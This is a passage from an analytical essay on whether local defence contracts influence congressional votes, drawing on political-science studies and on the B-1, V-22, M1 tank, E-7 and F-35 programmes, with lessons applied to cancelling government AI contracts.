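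The campaign mostly failed. In *Playing the Defense Jobs Card Isn't Working Anymore*, Hartung (2014) pointed out that most of the cuts went ahead, apart from a partial reprieve in December 2013, and that the predicted job losses never came. He concluded that job claims were losing their power but could still protect individual programmes such as the M-1 tank.

That concession limits how far his argument applies to a single contract. A cut to the total budget doesn't close any particular plant until the Pentagon decides which programmes to shrink, and under the 2011 law the cuts happened automatically unless Congress voted to stop them. Cancelling one programme threatens known plants in known districts, and their representatives can try to restore the money. Hartung thought there were too few F-35 jobs in too few places to decide the aircraft's funding, so it would have to win funding on its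 merits. Congress kept paying for it despite its rising cost, but we can't tell from that alone whether the jobs or the aircraft itself persuaded members.

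## Estimating how far local money changes legislators' votes

Robert Leggett, a California Democrat, was among the members of the House Armed Services Committee most eager to cut military spending, but he also lobbied hard for the naval shipyard and the air base in his district. He said he had to be "picky and choosy about what I try to terminate" because he wasn't going to put 8,000 constituents who worked on a submarine out of a job.

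Ray (1981), in *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives*, used Leggett to separate two questions that people often treat as one. Ray thought a member with 8,000 constituents working on a defence contract would almost certainly vote to keep it, but he wanted to know whether those jobs would also make the member vote for what the Pentagon wants in general. The distinction matters because Congress seldom votes on a single contract. Most of its defence votes are on a whole bill or on an amendment that changes one part of the budget.

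A legislator's support for a local weapons programme can differ from their votes on defence spending overall. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont regularly votes against the yearly defence bills, but he fought to have F-35 fighters based with the Air National Guard in Burlington. Thorpe's *One Budget Line Congress Can Agree On* pairs him with Kay Granger, a conservative Republican whose Texas district included the Fort Worth plant that assembles the aircraft.

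Rebecca Thorpe, a political scientist at the University of Washington, told UW Today, the university's news service, that hundreds of case studies show members of Congress fighting for weapons built in their states and districts. But she said most statistical research suggests that defence money does not systematically change members' support for military spending.

Part of the puzzle probably comes from how the cases are chosen. The press covers members who defend a local plant, but not those who vote against a programme despite having a small subcontractor in the district. Statistical studies include both groups.

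### What predicts votes on weapons and budgets

The typical study compares the recorded defence votes of legislators who have the same party and ideology but whose states or districts receive different amounts of defence money. If local money changes votes, those whose states or districts receive more should vote for defence more often.

Several researchers had tested this for the Senate by the time Ray wrote. They found that senators from states with an unusually large share of defence money were slightly more likely to be hawks, but that party and ideology seemed to matter more. Similar tests for the House gave the idea little support. Ray also mentions two doves from states with a lot of defence money, Ernest Gruening of Alaska and Ralph Yarborough of Texas, whom voters may have punished for their views. Both men had other reasons to lose, so their election defeats are weak evidence.

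Local money should matter most in votes on a particular weapon, so later researchers studied those votes. Richard Fleisher found in 1985 that senators' ideology explained their votes on the B-1 bomber much better than the work the aircraft brought to their states. James Lindsay reached similar conclusions in 1990 about votes on strategic weapons (long-range nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers), and in 1991 about votes on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield.

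Kenneth Mayer's 1991 book on the political economy of defence contracting comes closest to a test of what Spinney called political engineering. Mayer accepted that contractors spread subcontracts widely and advertise this to Congress, but he found little sign that the subcontracts won votes. This fits the economic evidence, because a subcontract worth a few million dollars creates very few jobs in the place that receives it.

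More recent work reached similar conclusions. Carlos Seiglie and Jun Xiang studied House votes in the 2011–2013 Congress, and Peace Science Digest's *Why Do U.S. Congress Members Vote for Military Spending?* summarises their results. Party mattered most. The House passed that Congress's defence authorisation bill by 299 votes to 120, and the opponents included 104 Democrats but only 15 Republicans. Members were also more likely to support military spending if their districts had more veterans, and less likely if they had more college graduates. Having a base or an arms manufacturer in the district made no apparent difference.

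Seiglie and Xiang also found more support for military spending where unemployment was low, the opposite of what one would expect if members mainly valued defence spending as a source of jobs. But defence work may itself have kept unemployment down in some of those districts, so the result is only weak evidence against that explanation.

These studies share two weaknesses. First, their measures of local money are often crude. Seiglie and Xiang recorded whether a district had an arms manufacturer, which treats a small workshop in a big city like a plant that employs a tenth of a town. Second, researchers usually control for ideology using a member's other votes, some of which concern defence. If a local shipyard has made a member more hawkish over twenty years, the ideology score already includes that change, so researchers attribute the shipyard's effect to ideology.

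The studies are good evidence against the claim that a contractor can win a vote by placing a subcontract, but weaker evidence that local money has no influence.

### Bartels's estimate in dollars

Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, estimated the effect of local money in dollars. In late 1981 the House voted three times on the Pentagon's appropriation for fiscal 1982, the first of Reagan's presidency: on an amendment to cut 2% from weapons purchases and research, on the bill itself, and on the $199.69 billion compromise with the Senate.

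Bartels used the three votes to infer roughly how much each member wanted to spend. On the amendment, for instance, members chose between $197.44 billion and about $195.78 billion, so those who voted for it probably preferred a total below the midpoint of $196.6 billion. He then estimated how the preferred total varied with voters' opinions on defence, federal taxes per head, the member's party, Reagan's local popularity and the Pentagon's spending per head.

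With other factors held constant, an extra $1,000 of Pentagon spending per head was associated with support for $7.70 billion more in defence money. The standard error was $3.68 billion, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about $0.5 billion to $14.9 billion. There was probably some effect, but it could have been tiny or large.

Spending in the members' states averaged $454 per head and ranged from $109 to $1,288, so a gap of $1,000 per head is larger than the data usually contain. A gap of $500 is more realistic, and in Bartels's estimates it is associated with a difference of $3.85 billion, or about 2% of that year's budget (95% range 0.1% to 3.7%).

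| Difference between two members, other things equal | Gap in the defence budget they prefer |
| --- | --- |
| One state gets $259 more per head, a typical difference | $2.0 billion |
| One state gets $500 more per head | $3.9 billion |
| One is a Republican and the other a Democrat | $3.9 billion |
| One district's voters are more hawkish by a typical amount | $6.0 billion |
| One state gets the most money per head and the other the least | $9.1 billion |

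In 1981, a typical difference in local money mattered about half as much as party and a third as much as voters' opinions. Money also works partly through those opinions. In Bartels's data, an extra $1,000 per head went with a rise of 0.29 points in local opinion, on a seven-point scale from greatly cutting defence to greatly increasing it. Each point went with $12.87 billion, so this adds about $3.7 billion to the direct effect. With both effects included, $500 per head goes with $5.7 billion, or nearly 3% of the budget. This is a rougher estimate than the 2% for the direct effect alone, because the link between money and opinion is uncertain.

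The study has several limits as evidence about contracts. Bartels had spending data only by state, so a member with a missile plant in the district counted the same as a colleague at the other end of the state. This probably makes the local effect look weaker than it was. His sample was the 108 members whose districts were in a national opinion survey, and the final estimate used 96 of them. The spending figure includes military salaries as well as contracts. 1981 was also an unusual year, because after the hostage crisis in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, voters in 107 of the 108 districts favoured higher defence spending on average.

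The estimate also describes a whole state's military income, which is far larger than any one contract. Suppose an AI contract brings $100 million a year to an average-sized state of about 6.8 million people. That is roughly $15 per head, or a little over $3 at 1979 prices. By Bartels's estimate, this would be associated with about $25 million more support for defence spending, or about a hundredth of one per cent of a $200 billion budget. A single contract of that size won't change how anyone votes on the defence budget, though it may well change how hard a member fights for it.

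Bartels found that a member who had won by the narrowest possible margin was less than 5% more responsive to local opinion than one who had faced no opponent. This weakens Spinney's claim that members keep programmes for fear of losing votes, because that fear should make members who barely won their seats the most sensitive to their voters. Members seem to follow their districts for other reasons too, such as a sense of duty or opinions they share with their neighbours. A safe seat is therefore no reason to expect a legislator to accept the loss of a local plant.

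### Districts with little other industry

Thorpe thinks earlier researchers found so little effect because they averaged over districts that differ greatly in economic reliance. She uses that term for how much a district depends on defence work because it has little other industry.

In her 2014 book *The American Warfare State*, Thorpe tested this by combining the locations of major defence firms' plants with 34 House votes from 1993 to 1998. The votes concerned cuts to the whole defence budget, disputed weapons such as the B-2 bomber and missile defence, and arms sales. She scored each member from 0 to 1 by the share of votes cast on the pro-military side. With 435 districts in each of three Congresses, this gave 1,305 scores.

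Her measure of reliance multiplies the number of defence facilities in a district by how thinly populated it is. She found that the most consistent supporters of military spending came disproportionately from reliant districts, and concluded these members gain politically from defence spending whatever is happening in the world.

The average score was 0.88 for Republicans and 0.41 for Democrats, according to Thorpe's summary of the data. That gap of 47 percentage points is far larger than any effect researchers have attributed to contracts. A Republican who already votes for defence 88% of the time can't become much more supportive, so any effect that reliance on defence money has on these votes must come mostly from Democrats, or from the few Republicans who might otherwise have voted against their party.

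Sparse population is an imperfect proxy for a lack of other industry. Thorpe lists 83 economically reliant districts for 2005 and 2006, about one in five, of which Republicans held 54 and Democrats 29. Many fit that description well, such as Alaska, Wyoming and rural Mississippi. The list also includes Tom Cole's Oklahoma district, whose air base was at stake in the E-7 dispute. But it includes Anna Eshoo's Silicon Valley district too, which had ten defence facilities and many other employers. Comparing a contract's jobs with local employment avoids this error.

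### Does the money follow the supporters?

If the members whose districts get the most defence money also vote for the most defence spending, the money may have won them over. But agencies and contractors may instead have sent the money to members who already agreed with them. It is also possible that people who live near bases and plants elect hawkish members, in which case local money matters a great deal without changing any legislator's mind.

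These explanations lead to different predictions about a new contract. If money wins members over, placing work in a critic's district should reduce that member's opposition. If money goes to existing supporters, most members whose districts receive work would have voted for the programme anyway. If voters elect members who support the programme, a new contract will have little effect for years, until the workforce is large enough to influence an election.

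In *The Arsenal of Democracy*, Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf (2017) studied how the US government distributed $196 billion of supply contracts among the states during the Second World War. A state's existing manufacturing capacity explained over 60% of the variation in contract spending between states. Its likelihood of deciding the 1944 presidential election and its seats on the main military and appropriations committees explained almost none of it.

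During World War II, contracts went where the factories were. The same may not hold in peacetime, because the country was then fighting for survival and business executives ran the agencies that placed the orders. Rhode and colleagues note that New Deal spending, also under Roosevelt, did have a political element. They also found that war spending in a state did little to raise support for Roosevelt there, which gave him less reason to steer it for political gain.

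Better evidence of steering comes from an ordinary election, in 2006, when Democrats won control of Congress. Lin and Kasdin (2019), in *Contracts, Agency Vulnerability, and the Allocation of Federal Funds*, compared how federal contract sizes changed afterwards in Democratic and Republican districts. Agencies responded by giving larger contracts to Democratic districts. Because the comparison uses changes around the election, fixed differences between the districts can't explain the result. The shift was greater at agencies whose programmes the Bush administration had rated poorly.

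Legislators' power therefore affects where federal money goes, at least some of the time. The result covers federal agencies in general and isn't specific to weapons, but it is still a reason for caution when reading a map of contracts. An agency with a weak programme has the strongest reason to place work where it will please influential members, and weak programmes are also the ones somebody may later want to cancel.

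Lin and Kasdin open with a 2011 press release in which Dan Lipinski, an Illinois congressman, announced a $670,000 Pentagon contract for a maker of lift trucks and said it was supporting almost 40 jobs. At the cost per job that Park and colleagues estimated for prime contracts, $670,000 would create between two and three job-years. Lipinski was counting people who already worked there, but the release shows that members will claim credit for very small contracts. But members give up nothing by claiming credit, so their claims are weak evidence of whether they would trade away something else to keep a contract.

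Local money may influence votes partly through party. Thorpe (2016), in *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets*, notes that Democrats in Congress supported military spending more than Republicans did in the 1950s, and that the parties had swapped positions by the 1980s. Over the same decades, defence work went disproportionately to the South and West, and those regions became more Republican. If the parties switched positions partly because of where the money went, a study that holds party constant removes part of the effect it is trying to measure.

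The cause Thorpe identifies was plausibly one of several, because much else changed in those years. The Vietnam War turned many Democrats against military spending, and the South had reasons unrelated to defence plants for leaving the Democratic Party. Bartels found that Republicans in 1981 wanted $6.3 billion more for defence than Democrats did, but that only $3.9 billion of the gap remained once he allowed for differences between their districts. Those differences accounted for about two-fifths of the gap, and local money was only one of them.

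Benjamin Fordham's *Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* (2008) raises a related objection to the older studies. Using important Senate votes from 1947 to 2000, Fordham argued that researchers had defined economic interest too narrowly, because they counted the income a state earned from making weapons but ignored its stake in the aims of security policy. A state whose firms depend on overseas trade, for example, may gain from a strong navy even if it builds no ships. He also stressed that the effect of ideology on these votes had changed enormously over time, which makes it an unreliable baseline.

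Fordham's argument gives economic interests a larger role in defence votes, but the interests it adds do little to protect any particular contract. Wanting a strong navy because of trade gives a senator no reason to prefer one shipyard or software supplier over another.

### How a small effect can decide an outcome

A small average effect can still change the result of a close vote. In 30 of the 34 votes in Thorpe's set, more than 20 members would have had to switch sides to change the outcome. The other four were close, and two of those concerned the B-2 bomber.

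In June 1995 the House voted 219 to 203 against an amendment to remove $553 million for parts for two more B-2 bombers. The amendment would have passed if nine members had switched their votes. Two years later the House voted 216 to 209 against an amendment to remove $331 million for buying B-2s beyond the 21 already authorised, and four switches would have changed the result.

If reliance made a member just five percentage points more likely to support the bomber, and about 83 districts were reliant, as in Thorpe's later list, it would have added about four votes. The five-point figure is hypothetical, but it is only about a ninth of the gap between the parties. An effect that size would be hard to detect in a study of 108 members, yet it could have decided the 1997 vote. It would not have changed the outcome of most of the other 33 votes.

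Committees are smaller, and members often seek seats on those that matter to their districts. In 2021 the House Armed Services Committee considered a Republican amendment to raise President Biden's $715 billion defence proposal to $738.9 billion. Democrats had the majority on the committee, so the amendment needed some of their votes, and 14 of them voted for it, according to The Intercept (2021). They included Joe Courtney of Connecticut and Elaine Luria of Virginia, who represented coastal districts with large naval interests. Both districts appear on Thorpe's 2005–6 list under earlier members.

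Once the increase was in the bill, its opponents needed a majority to take it out. They proposed one amendment to remove the $23.9 billion and another to cut the approved total by 10%, and both failed by large bipartisan margins (Responsible Statecraft, 2021). Margins that wide suggest that the full House was content with the higher figure, so local interests on the committee were probably not decisive here. But the episode shows why a committee has more influence than its number of votes implies. The committee sets the starting point, and a programme it has quietly restored may never face a separate vote.

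Studies that count only House or Senate floor votes miss what happens in committee. Lindsay, in *Congress and Nuclear Weapons*, therefore analysed behaviour in committees as well as on the floor, and added case studies of the Trident submarine and three missile programmes. The fights in the case studies tend to happen in committee, which may be another reason why their findings differ from the statistical results.

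Vote trading can completely hide the effect of local money. In an invented example, three programmes each have 75 different committed supporters in the House. Each programme would lose alone, but if the three groups agree to support one another, each programme starts with 225 of the 435 votes, a majority. A researcher who studied the first programme would find that members with a local stake in it voted just like 150 members without one, and might conclude that local money had no influence, even though it was the reason all 225 voted as they did.

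Ray cites the classic real example, a large rivers and harbours bill that can include something for a majority of districts. Military construction works similarly. In November 1997 the House voted 352–6 to overturn President Clinton's cancellation of 38 military construction projects worth $287 million. The projects averaged under $8 million each, and hardly any member had a direct interest in more than one or two. Some members were also defending Congress's control over spending, because Clinton had used a new power to cancel single items. Even so, when 352 members vote the same way, no statistical method can detect the influence of the projects in their own districts.

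### A rule of thumb for one contract

The evidence supports judging how much resistance a contract could raise in Congress by counting the districts that rely on it and the members from those districts who sit on the committees that decide its funding. The total number of districts with some share of the work deserves little weight.

The defence appropriations subcommittees matter more than the rest of the armed services and appropriations committees, and a chair matters more than an ordinary member. Cole could question Hegseth about the E-7 as chairman of House Appropriations, which gave him more influence than a backbencher with as many jobs at stake would have had.

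Two invented contracts show how the count can reverse the impression that a supplier map gives.

| | Contract A | Contract B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Districts with some of the work | 180 | 14 |
| Districts that rely on it | 2 | 6 |
| Members from reliant districts on the deciding committees | 0 | 3 |
| Extra floor votes, if reliance adds five percentage points | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Contract B would probably be harder to cancel than Contract A, although A looks far better protected on a map. Neither contract has enough districts that rely on it to affect a vote of the whole House. But B has three members who can restore its funding before the House votes, and who can offer their support on other programmes in return.

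In Thorpe's data on contract awards, one House member in five sat on a defence committee, so a contract spread over 14 districts would reach about three committee members by chance. Finding three on the list is therefore no evidence that anyone chose the districts to reach them. Whether anyone did doesn't matter for judging if the contract will survive.

No researcher has established a cut-off for when a district relies on a contract, so deciding takes some judgement. An official can rank districts by the contract's share of local jobs, then check whether, in the districts near the top, the people who would lose their jobs could find similar work within commuting distance. For a rough check on whole states, the Pentagon's Office of Local Defense Community Cooperation ranks them by defence spending as a share of their economies. Inkstick's *Here's Why the Pentagon Won the Debt Limit Deal*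 uses these figures to help explain why Congress favours the Pentagon over other departments.

This count excludes campaign contributions. According to Responsible Statecraft, the weapons industry gave House members about $15.6 million in the 2020 election cycle, or roughly $36,000 per seat. Seiglie and Xiang found that such contributions made members somewhat more likely to support military spending, though less so than party or the make-up of the district. As with local contracts, the direction of cause is uncertain, because firms prefer to give to members who already agree with them. A firm with few workers in any district can still have allies in Congress, so an official should check donations to members of the deciding committees separately.

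A licence for an AI model may support no identifiable jobs in any district. If so, it scores zero on reliance, and opposition to ending it is more likely to come from the agency's staff and the supplier's lobbyists than from a member of Congress defending a local employer.

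## Why some weapons programmes survived attempts to end them

Local defence spending changes few votes on average, but Congress has repeatedly kept weapons that a president or defence secretary wanted to stop. Four well-documented cases are the B-1 bomber, the V-22 transport aircraft, the M1 tank and the E-7 radar aircraft. Jobs were at stake in all four, but the weapons may also have survived because of a real military need, a service that wanted them, the lack of a replacement, or a new president.

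### The B-1 bomber

Late in 1976 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, authorised the first production contracts for the B-1, a bomber the Air Force wanted to fly into Soviet airspace. Congress had already provided $1.53 billion for that fiscal year. Of this, $1.05 billion was for factory tooling, the first three production aircraft and materials for later ones, according to the Department of Defense's *Statement by the Secretary of Defense*.

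While campaigning for president, Jimmy Carter called the B-1 bomber "wasteful of taxpayers' dollars" (Hughes and Sheehan, *Carter Cans B-1 Bomber, Will Keep Cruise Missile*). The Air Force had asked for 244 aircraft, at a projected cost of about $24 billion, but Carter cancelled production on 30 June 1977. His advisers argued that old B-52s could do the job more cheaply by launching new cruise missiles from outside Soviet airspace.

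About 40,000 people were already working on the B-1, from Long Island and Cincinnati to Los Angeles and Seattle, and its builders were about to hire thousands more, according to Time's *Carter's Big Decision*. The Air Force also lobbied for the aircraft. Responsible Statecraft's *When Carter killed the B-1 Bomber* describes uniformed Air Force lobbyists and peace campaigners standing on opposite sides of the House door before a vote on ending production. In July 1977 Carter asked Congress to rescind $462 million of the B-1 money (Carter, *Budget Rescissions Message to the Congress*, 1977). Congress did not approve the request, according to an October letter from GAO (1977), but the bomber did not go into production.

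When Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber, he let research and testing continue. Three prototypes kept flying until 1981, according to *From Cancelled to Combat*, a blog post by MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in military jets. Carter had also said he might change his mind if relations with the Soviet Union got much worse, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate*, published after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Congress then voted money for a new long-range combat aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Ronald Reagan cited the cancellation in his campaign as proof that Carter was weak on defence, and in January 1982 the Air Force ordered 100 B-1Bs from the prime contractor, Rockwell (The National Interest's *B-1B Lancer*).

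Jobs explain little of the B-1 bomber's survival, since they were also at stake in 1977, when Carter stopped production. By 1981, Soviet behaviour and the president had changed. Richard Fleisher's study of Senate votes on the bomber fits this reading, as it found that ideology mattered much more than local work. Carter's choice to keep testing was probably more important, because it let Reagan order an aircraft that already flew from a firm that still had the people and the data. That choice wasn't necessarily a mistake, since testing was an inexpensive precaution in case the cruise missile failed.

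### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. The Marine Corps wanted it to replace its ageing CH-46 transport helicopters. In April 1989, a month after a prototype first flew, the new defence secretary, Dick Cheney, dropped it from the budget. He had to find savings, and programmes not yet in production had the largest bills still to come. The Pentagon also thought the V-22 cost too much for a narrow mission that ordinary helicopters could do, according to GAO (1991).

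Congress disagreed, and the argument lasted through four budgets.

| Fiscal year | What the Pentagon did | What Congress did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | Dropped the V-22 and ended its production contracts | Provided $255 million for development |
| 1991 | Asked for no production money and tried to cancel $200 million left from 1989 | Provided $165 million for production and $238 million for research, and ordered the Pentagon to commit the $200 million |
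| 1992 | Refused to commit the new money until the summer of 1992 | Provided almost $800 million for new test aircraft |
| 1993 | Stopped resisting | Funded the programme in full |

The $200 million remained from the $333.9 million that Congress had provided for the first production aircraft. The Pentagon had used the other $133.9 million (40%) for termination costs and related liabilities, but the programme continued.

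GAO ruled in 1990 and 1991 that the Pentagon was unlawfully replacing Congress's policy on the V-22 with its own. It also acknowledged that the aircraft had problems with vibration, weight and software. The Los Angeles Times' *Chronology of the V-22 Osprey* (1997) records a prototype crash in June 1991 and another crash that killed seven people in July 1992. Congress had already responded to the technical objections by paying for more test aircraft to find out whether engineers could solve the problems. That is a reasonable response for a prototype, but a programme's supporters can repeat it for years. An official who expects poor test results to end an AI programme may get a larger test budget instead.

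John Kasich, a Republican congressman, complained with some justification that Congress had turned the 1989 defence bill "into a jobs bill" (Los Angeles Times, 1989). Members from Texas and Pennsylvania won the V-22's reprieve, and New York's members won $1.6 billion for 18 F-14 fighters, which Grumman built on Long Island. The Senate had voted to end the F-14, and the House kept it going for only one more year, temporarily preserving over 5,000 jobs (Los Angeles Times' *Conferees Said to Retain B-2, Cut ‘Star Wars’*), whereas the V-22 programme continued for decades.

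The Marines' support probably did much to save the V-22. Tracy (1992) explains in *The V-22 Controversy* that their commandant, General Alfred Gray, publicly supported the president's budget, as he had to. When members of Congress asked for his own opinion at hearings, he told them that the V-22 was the only acceptable replacement for the CH-46. The V-22's contractors had subcontractors in 47 states and recruited business leaders who had once served in the Marines. Its supporters in Congress ranged from Ron Dellums on the left to Bob Dornan on the right. Tracy thought that without the Marines the aircraft would have looked like a local spending project and would probably have been cancelled.

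Tracy was a Marine lieutenant colonel, so he had reason to flatter the Corps. But the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Is Told to Stop Work on Plane Congress Wants* also reported that members of Congress who feared job losses had joined forces with the Marines' traditional allies. The comparison with the F-14 is also imperfect, because the Navy already had hundreds of F-14s and the Marines had no V-22s in service.

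Tracy also offers a more cynical theory, that Cheney cancelled the V-22 to distract Congress from programmes he cared about more. Tracy's evidence is that Congress gave Cheney about 95% of what he asked for in fiscal 1990, but Tracy also says that share was normal, so it doesn't support the theory.

The Pentagon approved production of the V-22 in 1997, and Congress had provided $16.4 billion for the programme by fiscal 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). In 2011 the House was still voting on whether to cut the V-22's funding, and it kept that year's remaining $415 million by 326 votes to 105 (HeliHub, 2011).

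### The M1 tank

The Army wanted to pause building and upgrading its main tank, the M1 Abrams, from 2013 to 2016 and start again in 2017 with a newer version. General Ray Odierno, its chief of staff, told Congress that the pause would save over $3 billion. The Army had more than 5,300 tanks, and roughly 3,000 of them sat unused in the California desert, according to Davis (2014) in *Politics and Procurement*.

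General Dynamics upgraded tanks in Lima, Ohio, at a government-owned plant that employed nearly 700 people and was the town's fifth-largest employer. Three times between 2011 and 2013, well over a hundred members of the House wrote to the Pentagon asking it to continue the upgrades. Congress added $255 million to the 2012 budget to upgrade 49 tanks and $136 million to the 2013 budget to upgrade 33 more. That comes to about $280,000 a year for each worker at the plant, although some of the money went to suppliers.

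Congress could not justify buying the tanks by citing a service that wanted them, a shortage or a new president. Jim Jordan, the Republican who represented Lima, had supported automatic cuts to federal spending, but he defended the plant by saying "my job is to represent the 4th Congressional District". However, only about a quarter of the 173 members who signed the 2012 letter came from Ohio, Pennsylvania and Michigan, the states with most to gain. The tank had 882 suppliers around the country, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly (2014), and some of the other signatories may have been defending one of them.

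Davis suspects that campaign money played a part. Almost 80% of the 173 signatories had received contributions from General Dynamics, and the company's weekly donations to members of the defence committees rose from about $7,000 to $20,000 or more around important budget dates in 2011. The timing looks bad, but the 80% figure means little unless we know what share of non-signatories also received money. The company said that it gave when members invited it to fundraisers and that it directed its money to members who already supported defence.

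The signatories also had military arguments. The National Guard was still using an older version of the tank, and they feared that the plant would lose skilled workers it could not easily replace. Odierno had said, "We don't believe we'll ever see a straight conventional conflict again." Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was such a conflict, so he was too confident. But the invasion doesn't show that the Army needed those 82 upgrades, given how many tanks it had in storage.

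### Orders for production lines about to fall idle

The tank fits an argument that the political scientist James Kurth made in the early 1970s. Kurth noticed that when a large aerospace plant was finishing one major contract, the government tended to give it another, often for a similar product. Lockheed's plant in Georgia, for example, went from the C-141 transport aircraft to the larger C-5. Kurth called this pattern the "follow-on" imperative. Officials want to keep a skilled workforce together and politicians want to avoid mass layoffs, so orders can keep coming even if nobody planned where the subcontracts would go.

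Kurth's argument explains better than Spinney's when Congress steps in. The Lima plant had worked on tanks for decades, but members of Congress started writing letters when the production line was about to stop.

The need to keep a production line open explains the other programmes less well. Grumman's F-14 line was also about to close, and Congress funded only one more year of production. Rockwell's production workers waited more than four years for the order that revived the B-1. The V-22 had no full production line to save. A plant may also receive one similar contract after another simply because it has the best people and tools for the job.

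Anyone can test this argument for a particular contract by comparing the cost of keeping the line running at its lowest workable rate with the cost of closing it, reopening it later and training a new workforce. If closing and reopening would cost less, the orders are mainly paying for local jobs. If it would cost more, keeping the line open may be good value even when nobody needs the product yet.

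### The E-7 Wedgetail

When Hegseth moved to cancel the E-7 in June 2025, its estimated price had risen from $588 million to $724 million per aircraft, and the Air Force doubted that it could survive near modern air defences. *DOD plans to cancel E-7A Wedgetail appear dead* (Mesch, 2025) reports that all four of the congressional committees that authorise or fund defence had put the money back by the end of July. In November, the law that ended the government shutdown included about $400 million for the aircraft (Stars and Stripes, 2025). Congress set the full-year total at $1.1 billion in early 2026.

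Boeing builds the E-7 from its 737 airliner, and Northrop Grumman makes the radar. But the most visible local interest was Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma, where the E-3 is based, in Tom Cole's district. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to add $108 million for an E-7 operations centre there (Mesch, 2025, *Senate authorizers seek $700M plus-up to E-7A Wedgetail program*).

The war with Iran helps to explain why the Pentagon reversed itself on the E-7 in May 2026, but it explains only part of the aircraft's survival. The four committees had acted eight months before a missile badly damaged an E-3 in Saudi Arabia. Congress already had military reasons to keep the E-7, because the E-3s were old and the satellites meant to replace them were not ready.

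The E-7 was also easier to save because Congress didn't have to give up other systems to keep it. The 2026 defence policy bill kept the E-7 while authorising four of the Navy radar planes that the Pentagon wanted as a substitute, and the full $1.06 billion requested for target-tracking satellites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Poised to Save E-7 Wedgetail in New NDAA*. Hegseth gave a similar reason for his reversal, telling Cole's committee that the Pentagon had dropped its "divest-to-invest mindset", in which it gave up existing systems to pay for new ones (Defense One's *In reversal, Hegseth now backs E-7 radar plane* (2026)).

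In March 2026 the Air Force awarded Boeing another $2.4 billion, bringing the contract to just over $5 billion (Breaking Defense, *Following congressional rebuke, Air Force awards E-7 contracts*). The Air Force now has seven E-7s on contract, all for development and testing, at an average cost of roughly $700 million each, including development. The House Appropriations Committee's 2027 bill would bar the Pentagon from ending the programme, according to the committee's Democrats. In August the Air Force began looking for firms that could supply training equipment for E-7 crews (Singsit 2026, *US Air Force launches market research for E-7 Wedgetail flight trainers*).

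The E-7 has survived as a development programme, but the Air Force has not committed to the original fleet of 26. Scanlon reports that the House committee told the Air Force to present a full purchasing plan with its 2028 budget request. That plan will be a better test of whether the programme is secure.

The failed attempt to cancel the E-7 did lasting damage. European allies dropped their own E-7 order in November 2025, and in July 2026 NATO chose a radar aircraft from the Swedish firm Saab. One analyst partly blamed the Pentagon's wavering (Novelly, 2026, *NATO snubs Boeing, picks Saab to build alliance’s next radar plane*). Fewer foreign buyers will probably raise the price of each aircraft the United States buys, so an official who tries and fails to cancel a programme can leave the government paying more for it.

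### The F-35 and the limits of re-scoping

Nobody has seriously tried to cancel the F-35 fighter, but it can serve as a test of whether officials can re-scope a large programme after costs rise and the product disappoints.

The Pentagon plans to buy 2,470 F-35s and expects to spend more than $2 trillion upgrading, maintaining and operating them over a 77-year life, according to GAO. The main upgrade, a hardware and software package called Block 4, is over $6 billion above its original estimate and at least five years late (GAO, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, 2025). Lockheed Martin delivered new aircraft an average of 238 days late in 2024, up from 61 days in 2023 (KERA News, 2025).

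The latest audit, GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026), covers how often the aircraft are fit to fly their missions.

| Share of time the F-35 fleet could perform | Fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one of its missions | 67% | 44% |
| All of its missions | 38% | 25% |

Only about 200 of the fleet's roughly 800 aircraft, or 25%, could perform all their missions at any given moment. Air Force officials blamed part of the 2025 fall in readiness on late software, which left new jets unable to perform their missions, and on scarce parts and corrosion (Marine Corps Times (2026)). The Pentagon wants to raise the share to 65% by 2030. According to TechRadar, it expects to need $13.7 billion more than it had planned through fiscal 2031, of which $2.2 billion is for the recovery effort and the rest covers running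 costs above earlier forecasts.

The Pentagon has responded by reducing what the F-35's Block 4 upgrade will include, and Congress made it manage the upgrade as a separate subprogramme with its own cost and schedule goals. But officials have kept the planned number of aircraft. Reducing the upgrade is probably easier politically than buying fewer aircraft, because most of the factory work depends on how many Lockheed builds.

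In 2001, Congress cut $513 million from V-22 production but added $80 million for research to fix the aircraft's defects, according to Aviation Week's *Lawmakers cut V-22 production by $513 million but add $80 million*. The V-22's strong supporters in Congress could accept a slower schedule because it was meant to produce a better aircraft. Similarly, an official who wants to limit an AI contract may meet less resistance by proposing to delay its expansion until the supplier fixes a stated fault than by proposing a permanent cut.

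### Conditions the survivors share

Setting the rival explanations side by side shows how little the four programmes have in common.

| Programme | Did the service that would use it want it? | What the executive offered instead | What else changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-1 | Yes | Cruise missiles, still in development | The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and a new president |
| V-22 | Yes | Helicopters, which the Marines rejected | GAO ruled that the Pentagon could not withhold the money |
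| M1 | No, the Army wanted a pause | Tanks it already had, then a new version | Nothing obvious |
| E-7 | Not in 2025, though six of its former chiefs of staff urged Congress to save it | Navy radar planes, then satellites | War with Iran |

Legislators could make a military case for each weapon, though the case for the M1 was weak. For three of the four, cancellation was harder to defend because the executive's preferred alternative either did not exist yet or had been rejected by its intended users.

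The other shared condition is that work never completely stopped. Carter kept the B-1 prototypes flying, Cheney accepted continued research on the V-22 while he blocked production, Lima kept upgrading tanks, and Boeing kept building the two E-7 prototypes. When the politics changed, each firm still had its staff and hardware to show. An agency that stops using an AI system but keeps paying the supplier to develop it also keeps open the option of reviving it, and should do so only if it wants that option.

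This section covers these four programmes because they survived, so their histories do not prove that these conditions protected them. Kasich complained in 1989 that Congress had rejected almost all of Cheney's proposed terminations, so winning another year of funding was common at the time and does little to predict whether a programme will last. To find out which conditions matter, we need to check whether programmes that ended also had them. The F-22 fighter had a working production line and suppliers across most of the country, but in 2009 Congress let its production end.

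## How large, widely spread programmes have been cancelled

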